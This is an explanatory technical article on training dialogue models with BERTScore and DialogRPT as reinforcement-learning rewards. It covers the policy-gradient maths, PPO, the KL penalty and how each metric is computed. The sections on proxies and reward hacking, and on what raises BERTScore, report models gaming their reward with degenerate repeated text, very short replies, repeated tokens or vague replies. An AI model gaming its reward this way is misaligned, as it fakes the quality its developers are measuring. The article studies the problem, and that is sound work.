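# BERTScore and DialogRPT as reward signals for training dialogue models

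## How a dialogue model is trained on an automatic score

BERTScore measures how close a generated reply is to one that a person wrote, and DialogRPT predicts how Reddit users would have received a reply. Researchers built both automatic scores to evaluate or rank existing text, and some have since used them as the reward in reinforcement learning of dialogue models. Each reply the model writes gets a score, and training adjusts the model so that later replies score higher. The main difficulty in judging this kind of training is telling whether scores rose because the replies got better or for reasons that have little to do with good conversation.

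### Learning from human replies

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which has about 50,000 entries in the GPT family. The software draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process. In reinforcement learning, a rule like this, which gives each possible next action a probability, is called a policy.

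Developers usually begin with teacher forcing. They take a recorded conversation, feed the model everything up to some point in the human reply, and adjust the model so that the token the person actually wrote next becomes more probable. Summed over the reply, the quantity to minimise is

L = − Σₜ log p(wₜ | x, w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

where x is the conversation and w₁, w₂ and so on are the tokens of the human reply. A token to which the model gave a probability of one half adds about 0.7 to this loss, and a token at one in a hundred adds about 4.6.

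Teacher forcing trains a model to match the exact words of a transcript, even when another reply would be just as good. Suppose a student of English writes "Yesterday I have gone to the cinema", and the teacher in the transcript answers "Nearly! With 'yesterday' we say 'I went'." Asking "Which tense do we need for a finished day?" would also be a good reply, and perhaps better teaching, but the loss at the first position falls only as the model shifts probability to "Nearly" from other openings, including "Which". *On the Effectiveness of Offline RL for Dialogue Response Generation* (Sodhi, Wu and colleagues, 2023) calls exact matching a needlessly hard objective because people can express the same content in many ways. A related problem is that models that learn only to imitate tend to give dull replies. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation* (Li, Monroe and colleagues, 2016)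 notes that they tend to overuse "I don't know", which is frequent in conversational data and fits almost any question.

Teacher forcing also creates a mismatch between training and use. In training, the model always continues text written by a human, but in use it continues its own text, including any mistakes. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues called this exposure bias in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015) and argued that errors accumulate along the sentence. How much harm it does is disputed. *Flipped Classroom* (2022), a paper on time series forecasting, cites 2019 work by He and colleagues that found the effect in language generation milder than generally believed. The problem of wording is therefore a stronger reason to go beyond teacher forcing.

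### Learning from a reward

Reinforcement learning does not require the reply to use particular words. Sodhi and colleagues define the state as the dialogue so far plus the part of the reply the policy has already written, and the action as the next token. In the tutoring example, the initial state is the student's sentence. The policy samples "Which", then "tense", and continues until it samples an end-of-reply token or reaches a length limit. A scoring program runs only after the reply is complete and returns one reward for all of it, such as 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1.

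Ordinary calculus cannot carry this number back into the model, because a series of discrete choices between tokens lies in the way. The policy gradient gets round the obstacle by treating the policy's own reply as something to imitate or avoid:

∇J = E[ (R − b) · Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

Here J is the average reward, π is the policy, sₜ is the state at step t, aₜ is the token drawn at that step, R is the reward for the finished reply, b is a baseline, and E is the average over sampled replies. Changing the model's parameters in the direction ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) makes that token more probable in that state. The update is the same as in teacher forcing, except that the target is the policy's own token and R − b sets the size and sign of the step.

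The baseline is an estimate of the reward the policy would normally get. With rewards between 0 and 1 and no baseline, training would raise the probability of the tokens in every sampled reply, though by less for poor replies than for good ones. With a baseline of 0.6, a reply with a reward of 0.8 becomes more probable and one with a reward of 0.5 becomes less probable. Subtracting the baseline reduces the noise in the updates without changing their average direction, which matters because each update uses few samples. Ranzato and colleagues estimated the baseline with a linear regression on the model's internal state, and Li and colleagues used a separate neural network.

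A single score for a whole reply doesn't show which tokens contributed to it. Later methods train a value function to predict the remaining reward at each token. They replace R − b with the advantage Aₜ, which is the difference between the outcome and that prediction.

A policy that starts by generating random text would almost never produce a reply worth reinforcing. Ranzato and colleagues could not get such a run to converge in a reasonable time, so they started from a model trained on human text. They then gradually replaced supervised training with the reward, beginning with only the last two or three words of each sentence. Starting from a supervised model is still the normal practice.

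### Limits on how far the policy moves

Generating replies is slow, so developers like to make several updates from one batch. After the first update the batch no longer represents what the policy now writes, and further updates can wreck it. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), restrains these updates. It tracks the ratio rₜ between a token's probability under the new policy and its probability under the policy that generated the batch, and maximises the average of

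min( rₜ Aₜ , clip(rₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aₜ )

with ε at 0.2, for example. Take a token that had a probability of 0.10. If its advantage is positive, the objective stops improving once the probability passes 0.12, and if its advantage is negative, it stops improving below 0.08. Taking the minimum means that a change in the wrong direction still counts in full. On seven simulated robot tasks, scaled so that a random policy scored 0 and the best result 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with this clipping and −0.39 without it.

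Clipping restrains each round of updates, but many small rounds can still carry the policy a long way. The KL penalty acts on the total distance. Its name comes from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, subtract it from the reward:

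R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / ρ(y | x) )

where r is the score of reply y to conversation x, ρ is the model from which training started and β sets the strength. A reply that has become ten times as probable as it was at the start costs 2.3β. The penalty keeps the policy close to the sort of text on which the score is valid, and it preserves some of the fluency of the original model. Developers can fix β or let it vary; Ziegler and colleagues raised or lowered it by at most two percent per step to hold the divergence near a chosen target.

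How well the penalty works depends on the model it is anchored to. Ramamurthy, Ammanabrolu and colleagues (2022) found in *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* that when the starting model could barely do the task, the trained policy learned to repeat pieces of its input. Anchoring the penalty to a model with supervised training on the task reduced this repetition.

The same researchers proposed natural language policy optimisation (NLPO), a version of PPO that masks unlikely tokens. They suspected that training is unstable because the policy chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at every step, far more actions than most reinforcement learning algorithms handle well. NLPO keeps a copy of the policy and updates it only at intervals. At each position, it selects the copy's most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to a threshold, 0.9 in the main version,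 and gives all other tokens zero probability during sampling. After "With 'yesterday' we say 'I", for example, a handful of past-tense verbs might remain. Because the copy is updated during training, the mask can reflect what the policy has learned about the task, whereas the reference model in the KL penalty stays fixed.

NLPO's gain over PPO can be small. In one test, a small GPT-2 model was trained to continue film reviews as positively as possible, with a sentiment classifier as the reward. Ramamurthy and colleagues report a sentiment score of 0.611 for NLPO and 0.602 for PPO, with nearly the same fluency.

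### Where the reward comes from

Human judgement is the obvious source of scores for training, but collecting it costs money. Ziegler and colleagues collected 5,000 comparisons to teach a model a style of writing and 60,000 to teach it to summarise. The judgements were also noisy. When the researchers picked the best of four texts, they agreed about 60 percent of the time, against 25 percent by chance. A single training run generated two million texts, so people could rate only a small share, and a program fitted to their ratings had to score the rest.

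A developer can also write the reward by hand. Li and colleagues did so for open-ended chat, with three formulas meant to capture what keeps a conversation going:

- Ease of answering. They listed eight dull replies, such as "I have no idea", and rewarded a turn when a supervised model gave those replies a low probability as the next turn.
- Information flow. They took vector representations of two consecutive turns by the same speaker and used the negative logarithm of the cosine similarity between them, so that a speaker who repeated the same content lost reward.
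- Coherence. They added the log-probability of the reply given the preceding two turns to the log-probability of the last turn given the reply, each divided by the length of the text it predicts.

The total reward gave coherence a weight of 0.5 and the other two terms 0.25 each. Li and colleagues included coherence because a reply might otherwise score highly while being ungrammatical or beside the point. The measures are crude. The list of dull replies has only eight sentences, and Li and colleagues could only argue that other dull replies would probably lie near these in the model's representation. A tutor who patiently repeats a correction would lose reward for information flow.

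Learned scores looked like a solution because they are already trained on large amounts of text, take little compute to run, and had on the whole agreed with human judgement better than earlier counts of overlapping words. Ramamurthy and colleagues called automatic metrics a promising compromise for these reasons, but warned that it is easy to find nonsense that gets a high neural score.

Learned scores differ in the input they need. A reference-based score, such as BERTScore, compares the generated reply with a reference, the reply a person wrote at that point in the conversation. BERTScore accepts a paraphrase more readily than teacher forcing does, but it still measures closeness to one particular answer. If the reference corrects the student's verb, a good question about tenses is at a disadvantage. The developer also needs a human reply for every training dialogue. A reference-free score,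 such as DialogRPT, needs only the dialogue and the generated reply. It can in principle give the question about tenses a high score, and a developer can apply it to conversations that have no human reply. But nothing in its calculation keeps the policy close to what a person said, so the policy can exploit any weakness in the score unless the KL penalty prevents it.

### Proxies and reward hacking

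Each of these rewards is a proxy, a measurable score that stands in for the quality one wants. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, call a proxy misspecified when it ranks outputs differently from the true objective. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) adds the condition that a proxy correlates with true quality on behaviour sampled from some starting policy, and optimising the proxy can break that correlation. A score that measures the quality of a model's replies reasonably well before training may therefore measure it poorly afterwards.

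Reward hacking occurs when a model raises its reward without improving the quality the reward is meant to measure, or while making it worse. Ziegler and colleagues produced an example by training a model to continue passages of fiction with no KL penalty, using a classifier of positive product reviews as the reward. In their samples, the model continued quite different passages with the same string, "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". The classifier rated such output 99.97 percent positive. Its scores were informative for ordinary reviews, but the model had learned to produce text very unlike them.

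Hacking can also be less obvious. With the penalty on, training against the same classifier produced readable fiction, yet human judges preferred a model trained on human comparisons in 77 percent of cases. In Ramamurthy and colleagues' film review test, removing the penalty raised PPO's sentiment score from 0.602 to 0.838, but it also raised perplexity, which increases as text becomes less natural, from 33.8 to 41.9. NLPO, which masks unlikely tokens, behaved almost identically to PPO without the penalty, so masking does not replace the penalty.

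Definitions of reward hacking vary. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy hackable if, for any two policies, one scores higher on the proxy and the other scores higher on the true reward. By that standard almost every score is hackable, since over all possible policies hacking is ruled out only if the proxy or the true reward is constant. The definition does not address how likely hacking is. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) uses the term more broadly, to include neglect of qualities that the score does not measure. The broader sense suits tutoring, where a reply can be fluent, friendly and close to the reference but teach the student nothing.

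### What each kind of evidence can show

Tests on fixed replies measure how well a score agrees with human judgement on replies that people or existing models have already written. This agreement is most of what matters for re-ranking, where a system generates several replies and keeps the highest-scoring one without training on the score. But these tests cannot show what a dialogue model will write after thousands of updates towards a higher score.

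Training runs can show whether an automatic score is a good reward, provided that someone judges the result by other means. A gain on the score used in training shows that the optimisation worked, but it is little evidence of anything else. For example, Ranzato and colleagues trained a summarisation model on ROUGE-2, which counts word pairs shared with a reference summary, and raised its ROUGE-2 score from 13.0 to 16.2. The model's score on BLEU, a different measure of overlap with the same references, fell from 8.2 to 5.8.

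In adversarial training runs, researchers train a policy to find bad replies that score well. If it succeeds, such replies exist and training can reach them, although an ordinary run with a KL penalty may never do so. Theoretical results describe when raising a proxy score reliably raises the quality it is meant to measure, but they depend on assumptions that are hard to check for real conversation. The limited direct evidence on BERTScore and DialogRPT as dialogue rewards comes chiefly from two small experiments in the BEA 2023 task, a competition on generating teacher replies in tutoring chats, so conclusions about the two scores rely heavily on indirect evidence.

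## How BERTScore is computed and what it rewards

*BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore et al., 2019) proposed the score for judging machine translations and image captions. It was meant to improve on BLEU and similar measures, which count the words and word sequences a text shares with its reference. For the reference "people like foreign cars", BLEU gives "people like visiting places abroad" a higher score than "consumers prefer imported cars", although only the second means the same thing. BERTScore compares vectors instead of spellings, so "imported" can count as a close match for "foreign".

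### From two texts to one number

BERTScore compares a candidate text with a reference. In dialogue training, the candidate is the reply the policy has just generated. An encoder, a pretrained model such as BERT or roberta-large, splits each text into tokens and turns every token into a vector that depends on its context, so "bank" gets different vectors in a sentence about money and a sentence about a river. The encoder computes these vectors in layers, and the middle layers work better for BERTScore than the last. Zhang and colleagues chose the layer for each encoder by comparing the resulting scores with human ratings of translations. For roberta-large, they chose layer 17 of 24.

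The program scales every vector to length one and multiplies each reference vector xᵢ with each candidate vector yⱼ. The product is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For a reference of k tokens and a candidate of m tokens, the result is a table of k × m cosines, from which the program computes three numbers:

R = (1/k) Σᵢ maxⱼ xᵢ·yⱼ

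P = (1/m) Σⱼ maxᵢ xᵢ·yⱼ

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Recall, R, is the average similarity between each reference token and its best match in the candidate. Precision, P, is the same average taken over the candidate tokens, each paired with its best match in the reference. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, so it stays low if either is low. Zhang and colleagues recommend F1 for general use because it did reliably well across their translation tests.

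Suppose the teacher in a transcript wrote "Say 'I went'" and the policy generates "Use 'went' here". Leaving out the quotation marks, the cosines might look like this (the values are invented):

| Reference token | Use | went | here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| I | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| went | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.40 |

Recall is the average of the highest value in each row (0.80, 0.50 and 0.90), which is 0.73. Precision is the average of the highest value in each column (0.80, 0.90 and 0.40), which is 0.70. F1, their harmonic mean, is 0.72.

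An optional step gives rare words more weight. The weight of a token is its inverse document frequency, or idf:

idf(w) = − log( share of reference sentences that contain w )

If "I" occurs in half of the references, "Say" in one in twenty and "went" in one in a hundred, their weights are 0.7, 3.0 and 4.6. Recall becomes a weighted average and rises from 0.73 to 0.83, because the poor match for "I" now hardly counts. Zhang and colleagues found that weighting clearly helped with image captions but only occasionally with translations, and they left it out of most of their experiments.

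### What a policy can do to raise the score

The table also shows how a policy could raise its reward by shortening the reply. Dropping the word "here" raises precision to 0.85 and F1 to 0.79, while recall stays the same. Cutting the reply to "went" raises precision to 0.90, its highest value, but lowers recall to 0.60. (This treats the vectors as fixed. In practice, removing a word also shifts the vectors of its neighbours a little.) Using precision alone as the reward would therefore train the policy to write very short replies. F1 limits the effect but doesn't remove it, since "went" still gets 0.72, the same as the full three-word reply.

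Short replies are also safer, because the policy generates them without access to the reference, and each token it adds can lower precision if nothing similar occurs there. Full stops, pronouns and stock openings are likely to find a match in almost any conversation, but a specific noun or an unexpected question is less likely to. Idf weighting partly counters this, because a token that occurs in nearly every reference has a weight close to zero.

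A model can also exploit greedy matching, because several candidate tokens can match the same reference token. For example, "went went went" would score about as well as "went". BLEU prevents this by letting each word sequence in the reference match only once. Zhang and colleagues compared greedy matching with a stricter method that looks for the best overall assignment between the two sets of tokens, and found no consistent gain from the stricter method. But they used output from translation systems that weren't trained to exploit the matching, so the comparison has little bearing on which method makes the safer reward.

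BERTScore's formulas don't include the dialogue. A reply that ignores the student's last question loses points only to the extent that it differs from the reference, and a reply that resembles the reference scores well even if it contradicts something said two turns earlier. A developer can put the dialogue in front of both texts before encoding them, so that the vectors reflect it, but the averages should then exclude the dialogue's tokens. If they included 20 tokens of dialogue along with a 10-token reply, two-thirds of the matches would be nearly perfect whatever the policy wrote, and the gap between replies that score 0.7 and 0.5 would shrink from 0.20 to about 0.07.

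Because BERTScore averages over tokens, small but decisive errors also lower the score only slightly. Zhang and colleagues report that BERTScore gave high similarity to a translation that had "English" where the reference had "the German language". In tutoring, a single wrong verb form in a long and otherwise faithful correction would have a similarly small effect on the score.

### One reference, many good replies

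In conversation, the most serious limitation is that people can answer the same turn in many ways, which researchers call the one-to-many problem. *Investigating Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems With Human Generated Multiple References* (Gupta, Mehri and colleagues, 2019) illustrates it with an emergency call in which the caller reports a break-in. In the reference reply, the operator asks when it happened, but could just as well ask whether anything was stolen or anyone is hurt, or promise to send someone. These replies differ from the reference in meaning as well as wording, so a metric that recognises paraphrase will not necessarily score them highly.

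A policy trained on many conversations of this kind maximises its average similarity to the replies people gave. This can increasingly favour vague replies as the number of good answers grows. Suppose, using invented similarities, that people choose equally often among n specific replies, each of which scores 1 against itself and 0.3 against the others. A policy that always picks one of them scores 0.3 + 0.7/n on average. If a vague reply scores 0.5 against every specific reply, the specific reply is better when n is 3, with an average of 0.53, but worse when n is 4, with an average of 0.475. Experiments are needed to show how well vague replies really score, but Gupta and colleagues also warn that evaluation against a single reference may favour models that say things like "I don't know". Li, Monroe and colleagues had hoped to use reinforcement learning to correct this same fault in supervised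 training.

More references would help. Gupta and colleagues asked crowd workers to write four further replies for each of 6,740 points in everyday dialogues, and scored each model's reply against the closest of the five references. They compared the scores with human ratings of appropriateness, using a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orderings and 0 for unrelated ones. They tested greedy matching with older, non-contextual word vectors, which works in much the same way as BERTScore, but did not test BERTScore itself. The correlation for greedy matching rose from 0.13 with one reference to 0.24 with five, and every other measure improved as well. *REAM#* (2021) reports that BERTScore also improves in open-domain dialogue when the added references are of high quality.

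BERTScore can use several references by comparing the candidate with each and keeping the highest score. Most dialogue datasets have only one human reply per turn, though, and a correlation of 0.24 is still low. Later work on dialogue evaluation treats the problem as inherent in this kind of score. *Evaluating Open-Domain Dialogues in Latent Space with Next Sentence Prediction* (2023) lists BERTScore among the measures that cannot handle it, and *CausalScore* (2024) cites several studies in which reference-based measures agreed only weakly with human judgements.

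### Raw scores, rescaled scores and the balance of rewards

Cosines can range from −1 to 1, but in practice BERTScore values lie in a narrow band. *Rescaling BERTScore with Baselines*, a note by the score's developers, puts the usual range with roberta-large between 0.85 and 0.95. In a discussion opened by dzf0023 (2023) on the software's project page, a maintainer said two random sentences score about 0.83 with this encoder, so a score of 0.85 may be only slightly better than chance.

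To make the numbers easier to read, Zhang and colleagues paired random sentences from web pages, computed the average score b of these pairs, and rescaled:

F̂ = (F − b) / (1 − b)

After baseline rescaling, a random pair of sentences scores about 0 and a perfect match still scores 1. The *bert-score* page on PyPI gives an example in which a raw F1 of 0.959 becomes 0.759. These figures imply a baseline of about 0.83, so rescaling multiplies differences between scores by about six.

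The baseline depends on the encoder, the layer and the language, so raw scores from different encoders can't be compared. Using a multilingual version of BERT, Zhang and colleagues gave one English-to-German translation system a raw score of 0.867 and a rescaled score of 0.656, which implies a baseline of about 0.61. With the English baseline for roberta-large, the same raw score would rescale to only 0.21. Rescaling reduces the problem but doesn't make scores from two encoders interchangeable. It fixes the average score for random pairs, but the encoder still determines how scores are spaced between that point and a perfect match.

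Rescaling BERTScore is a linear change with a positive slope, so it doesn't affect how replies are ranked or how well the scores correlate with human ratings. It can matter a good deal in training, though, because the reward usually has other parts. Suppose replies A and B have raw BERTScores of 0.93 and 0.90, and a second reward on a scale from 0 to 1 gives them 0.50 and 0.60. Adding the raw values gives 1.43 for A and 1.50 for B, so the policy learns to prefer B. After rescaling, the BERTScores are 0.59 and 0.41, the sums are 1.09 and 1.01, and the policy learns to prefer A instead.

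Rescaling BERTScore also changes how much the KL penalty matters. With β at 0.05, making a reply ten times more probable than it was under the starting model lowers the reward by about 0.12. A raw BERTScore gain of 0.03 is too small to offset that, but the same gain becomes 0.18 after rescaling, which is enough. Rescaling the score without changing β has the same effect as keeping raw scores and cutting β to about a sixth, so the policy can move much further from the starting model. Readers therefore need to know whether the scores were rescaled to interpret the β reported for a training run.

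Some training methods remove the issue by normalising the reward. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples several replies to the same prompt and compares them with one another. As Li, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, set it out, the advantage of a reply is

A = (r − r̄) / σ

where r̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. If BERTScore is the only reward, any linear change cancels out of this fraction. With several rewards, it cancels only if the developer normalises each of them before adding them up. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Decomposed Reinforcement Learning for Immersive Video Role-Playing*, did this when they trained a model to speak as film characters with BERTScore as one of four rewards. They could then give BERTScore a weight of 1.0 and two of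 the other rewards 0.8, and the weights meant roughly what they appeared to mean.

Normalising can amplify small differences whether or not they reflect quality. If all the replies in a group score within 0.002 of each other, dividing by σ turns those differences into full-sized advantages. This could happen with BERTScore, which Li, Chang and colleagues criticise for giving similar scores to clearly better and clearly worse answers. Another option is to fit the scale to one's own data. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026), a project on putting a language model's internal states into words, rescaled BERTScore with the standard baseline and then normalised it again between the 5th and 95th percentiles of 240,000 generated texts. This makes sense for a reward, because the texts a policy generates for one prompt differ much less from each other than random sentences from the web do.

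### The case for it as a reward

Despite these problems, BERTScore is practical. The developer doesn't have to collect any ratings, and Zhang and colleagues needed them only to choose the layer. It is also fast, scoring 192.5 pairs of sentences per second in their test on a consumer graphics card of the time. At that rate, scoring the two million texts in one of Ziegler and colleagues' training runs would take about three hours.

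BERTScore rewards paraphrase, but only to a limited extent. Zhang and colleagues tested it on sentence pairs built to mislead, such as "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York", which have the same words but different meanings. They measured how often a true paraphrase scored above a false one. BERTScore reached 0.685 and BLEU 0.527, where guessing gives 0.5. *Global Explainability of BERT-Based Evaluation Metrics by Disentangling along Linguistic Factors* (2021) reports a harder test of metrics of this family, which compared their scores for a true paraphrase with few shared words and a false one with many. On one of its datasets, the metrics clearly tended to score the false one higher. Copying the likely words of the reference is probably still the most reliable way for a policy trained on BERTScore to get a high score.

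Another advantage of a score built from token similarities is that a developer can divide it among the tokens instead of giving one number to the whole reply. BLEU is hard to divide because it multiplies together the results for sequences of one to four words. A common workaround credits each token with the change in BLEU it causes. Schmidt and Hofmann (2020), in *BERT as a Teacher*, point out that even for a perfect copy of the reference, this gives the first token a reward of 1 and all later tokens 0, because the score reaches its maximum after one correct word.

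Schmidt and Hofmann designed a relative of BERTScore that avoids this. It compares the contextual vector at each position t of the generated sentence with the vector at the same position in a reference:

Rₜ = exp( −γ ‖ φₜ(s) − φₜ(s*) ‖² )

Here φₜ is the vector at position t, s is the generated sentence, s* is the reference and γ sets how quickly the reward falls with distance. The sentence's reward is the average of the per-token rewards Rₜ. To compare a sentence with a whole corpus instead of one reference, they grouped the vectors of each word in the corpus into at most 100 clusters and used the nearest cluster centre.

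Schmidt and Hofmann tested their reward on a model that writes single sentences from scratch, trained on 500,000 short sentences from books. Used alone, the reward led the model to repeat function words and punctuation, so they mixed it with BLEU, giving their reward a weight of 0.25. The mixture lowered perplexity, as measured by GPT-2, to 118, compared with 224 for BLEU alone and 111 for real sentences. But the output was monotonous. The proportion of distinct four-word sequences was only 0.21, compared with 0.97 in the real data, and 95 percent of the sentences were direct speech, compared with 40 percent in the corpus. BLEU alone produced even more direct speech, 99 percent, so Schmidt and Hofmann attributed much of the problem to the training method. They didn't test dialogue, where the preceding turns would give the model more context for varying its sentences.

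BERTScore's precision can be split into one best match per candidate token. This split only roughly shows how much credit each token deserves, because F1 also includes recall, which averages over the reference's tokens, and because each token's vector depends on the words around it. When Schmidt and Hofmann replaced one word in a sentence at random, the vectors shifted noticeably across about seven words. A token can therefore lose reward because of a later mistake, and its share can't be known until the reply is complete.

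### Agreement with human judgement

Zhang and colleagues' main evidence comes from a 2018 translation competition, where they compared how BERTScore and human judges ordered pairs of translated sentences. For German to English, the rank correlation with human judgments was 0.550 for BERTScore and 0.415 for BLEU, which means that BERTScore ordered roughly 78 of every 100 pairs as people did and BLEU 71. For Chinese to English, the correlations were 0.264 and 0.178, or about 63 and 59 pairs in 100.

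BERTScore agreed much more closely with human ratings when its scores were averaged over all of a system's sentences. For German to English, the correlation for whole systems was 0.999. That figure is weak evidence that the score works as a reward, because a policy learns from the scores of individual replies. Random errors in those scores average out over thousands of updates, but consistent errors, such as scoring short replies too high, don't.

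The best choice among recall, precision and F1 can depend heavily on the task. Across twelve image-captioning systems, recall correlated with human preferences at 0.888, F1 at 0.322 and precision at −0.105. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the judges wanted captions to mention the main objects in the picture, which recall measures and precision doesn't. On a third task, shortening texts, recall agreed best with ratings of meaning (0.64) and precision with ratings of grammar (0.47).

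Zhang and colleagues did not include dialogue among their tasks. In the three tasks they used, the source sentence, picture or longer text largely determines what a good output should say, so a reference is a fair guide to all good outputs. A student's message in a tutoring chat determines far less about the teacher's reply, so the agreement they measured does not necessarily hold for tutoring.

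## How DialogRPT is trained and what it rewards

DialogRPT (Dialog Ranking Pretrained Transformers) scores a candidate reply from the conversation so far, called the context. Unlike BERTScore, it needs no reference reply. In *Dialogue Response Ranking Training with Large-Scale Human Feedback Data*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained it to predict which Reddit replies attract votes and further replies. They argued that a single annotator can't label how engaging a reply is, and that the task needs something more like a large collective vote, which years of Reddit voting provided.

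### From Reddit threads to pairs of replies

Reddit users comment on a post, answer each other's comments, and vote every comment up or down. Gao and colleagues treat the path from the post to a comment's parent as the context and the comment itself as the reply. They measure three kinds of feedback:

- Width is the number of direct replies to the comment.
- Depth is the length of the longest exchange that follows it.
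- Updown is the number of upvotes minus the number of downvotes.

A comment with three direct replies, one of which drew a further answer, has a width of 3 and a depth of 2. If it also has 17 upvotes and 3 downvotes, its updown is 14. Ranking comments by width gives much the same order as ranking them by depth, with a rank correlation of 0.86, but updown has a correlation of only about 0.35 with width and 0.33 with depth. Gao and colleagues suggest that people who have upvoted a comment may feel no need to reply.

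Raw counts are a poor guide to quality. A dull comment in a busy forum can collect more votes than a good one in a quiet forum, early comments get more attention than late ones, and users are influenced by how others have voted. Gao and colleagues therefore trained their models to compare two replies to the same context, posted within an hour of each other. The better-received reply must lead by a minimum margin and can't have more downvotes than upvotes. Because both replies come from the same forum and topic, differences between forums and topics don't affect the comparison. The one-hour limit reduces the advantage of posting early, but Gao and colleagues acknowledge that social influence and differences in visibility might still distort the comparisons.

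It is unclear whether training pairs had to meet the minimum score margin. The paper lists the margin among its rules for building pairs, but the DialogRPT project page says the thresholds apply only to validation. One reply must lead the other by 20 for updown or by 4 for width and depth, and the two must be at least half the ranking apart among replies to the same context. The test commands use the same thresholds, so the published accuracies describe fairly clear-cut cases. The replies a policy generates for one prompt will often be much closer in quality.

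The training set contains 133 million pairs of replies, all from 2011 and 2012. Roughly 88 million compare the feedback on two human replies, including 40.7 million for updown. The rest compare a human reply with a fake one, and Gao and colleagues used these to train separate models of human-likeness.

### The loss for one pair

Each model has 355 million parameters and starts from DialoGPT, a GPT-2-type model that had learned to write replies from 147 million Reddit conversations. An added linear layer turns the vector at the last token into a single number, h. For a context with a better-received reply and a worse-received one, the loss is

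L = − log( exp(h₊) / (exp(h₊) + exp(h₋)) )

where h₊ belongs to the better-received reply and h₋ to the other. When scoring a single reply, the program converts h to a value between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid function:

s = 1 / (1 + exp(−h))

One of the paper's examples has the context "I love NLP!" (natural language processing). The updown model gives 0.612 to a reply offering a free textbook and 0.171 to "Me too!". Inverting the sigmoid gives h = 0.46 for the textbook reply and h = −1.58 for "Me too!". The fraction in the loss is then 0.88, which is the model's estimated probability that the textbook reply gets more upvotes. If it did get more, the loss is 0.12, and training changes the model only slightly. If "Me too!" got more, the loss is 2.16, and the correction is much larger. Equal values of h would give a loss of 0.69 whichever reply got more upvotes.

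The loss depends only on the difference between the two values of h. Adding 2 to both would leave the loss at 0.12 but change the sigmoid scores to 0.92 for the textbook and 0.60 for "Me too!". Both sets of scores fit the training objective equally well. A score of 0.60 therefore doesn't mean that a reply is good, or that it is better than a reply with 0.50 in another conversation.

A developer who uses the sigmoid score as a reward still treats it as an absolute measure. Comparing several replies to the same context partly solves this, because the overall level of scores for that conversation then matters less. But the sigmoid also compresses differences near 0 and 1. In the example, the gap between the two replies shrinks from 0.44 to 0.32 after the shift, although the model's estimate of which one would win is unchanged. Using h as the reward and subtracting the average for each context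 would avoid this. Ziegler and colleagues normalised their reward model, which they had also fitted to comparisons, to mean 0 and variance 1 before training. That fixes the overall scale but doesn't remove any arbitrary differences in level between contexts.

### Popularity, relevance and human-likeness

The updown model picks the reply with more upvotes in 68.3 percent of test pairs, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Choosing by length alone achieves 53.1 percent, and choosing by the average popularity of a reply's words achieves 57.1 percent, so the model has learned more than a preference for long replies or popular words. Choosing by the probability that DialoGPT assigns to a reply achieves 48.8 percent, which is no better than guessing. Ranking all the replies to a context is harder than choosing between two with clearly different vote counts, and the rank correlation between updown's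 scores and the actual votes is only 0.295.

Gao and colleagues also trained two kinds of human-likeness model with the same loss. Human-vs-rand learns to score the real reply above a random human comment from elsewhere in the data. Human-vs-machine learns to score a human reply above one that DialoGPT generated for the same context. Because DialoGPT's replies can pass for human, the human replies in these 5.3 million pairs are all highly rated comments. The paper reports results for a model trained on both kinds of pair, and the project page also offers a separate human-vs-machine model.

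The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each model scored the intended reply higher.

| Model | More upvoted against less upvoted | Human against random | Human against generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updown | 68.3 | 52.6 | 66.7 |
| Human-vs-rand | 52.2 | 84.3 | 41.3 |
| Trained on random and generated replies | 52.2 | 86.4 | 88.0 |
| Ensemble | 66.6 | 75.8 | 82.1 |

The 52.6 percent in the first row means that updown barely distinguishes a reply to the conversation from a comment made in a different one, which is a serious risk when it is used as a reward. This is because both replies in every feedback pair used for training were real answers to the context, so relevance hardly helped to separate them. If a policy found a reply that scored well almost everywhere, such as an offer of free resources, updown would give it little extra reward for taking the student's question into account.

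Human-vs-rand measures relevance. Gao and colleagues mixed more than five real replies to a Reddit context with the same number of random ones and measured what share of the top-ranked half was real. The share was 88.6 percent for DialogRPT and 68.5 percent for BERTScore, even though BERTScore could compare each candidate with other human replies. But relevance is not enough to identify a good reply. Human-vs-rand scored DialoGPT's reply above the human one in almost 59 percent of pairs. A policy that starts from a fluent dialogue model may therefore already get a high score from human-vs-rand while writing dull replies.

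### How the ensemble combines the scores

To rank generated replies, Gao and colleagues wanted the probability that a reply is both human-like and preferred. They wrote this as the probability that it is human-like times the probability that people would prefer it if it were. The resulting score is

s(prefer) = π₀ · (w₁ s(width) + w₂ s(depth) + w₃ s(updown))

where π₀ is the human-likeness score and the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ control the influence of the three kinds of feedback. (The symbol π₀ has nothing to do with the policy π used earlier.)

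Multiplying the scores makes it harder for popularity to compensate for an irrelevant or unnatural reply. Suppose reply A has a human-likeness score of 0.2 and a feedback score of 0.9, while reply B has 0.8 and 0.25. Adding the scores favours A, by 1.10 to 1.05, but multiplying them favours B, by 0.20 to 0.18.

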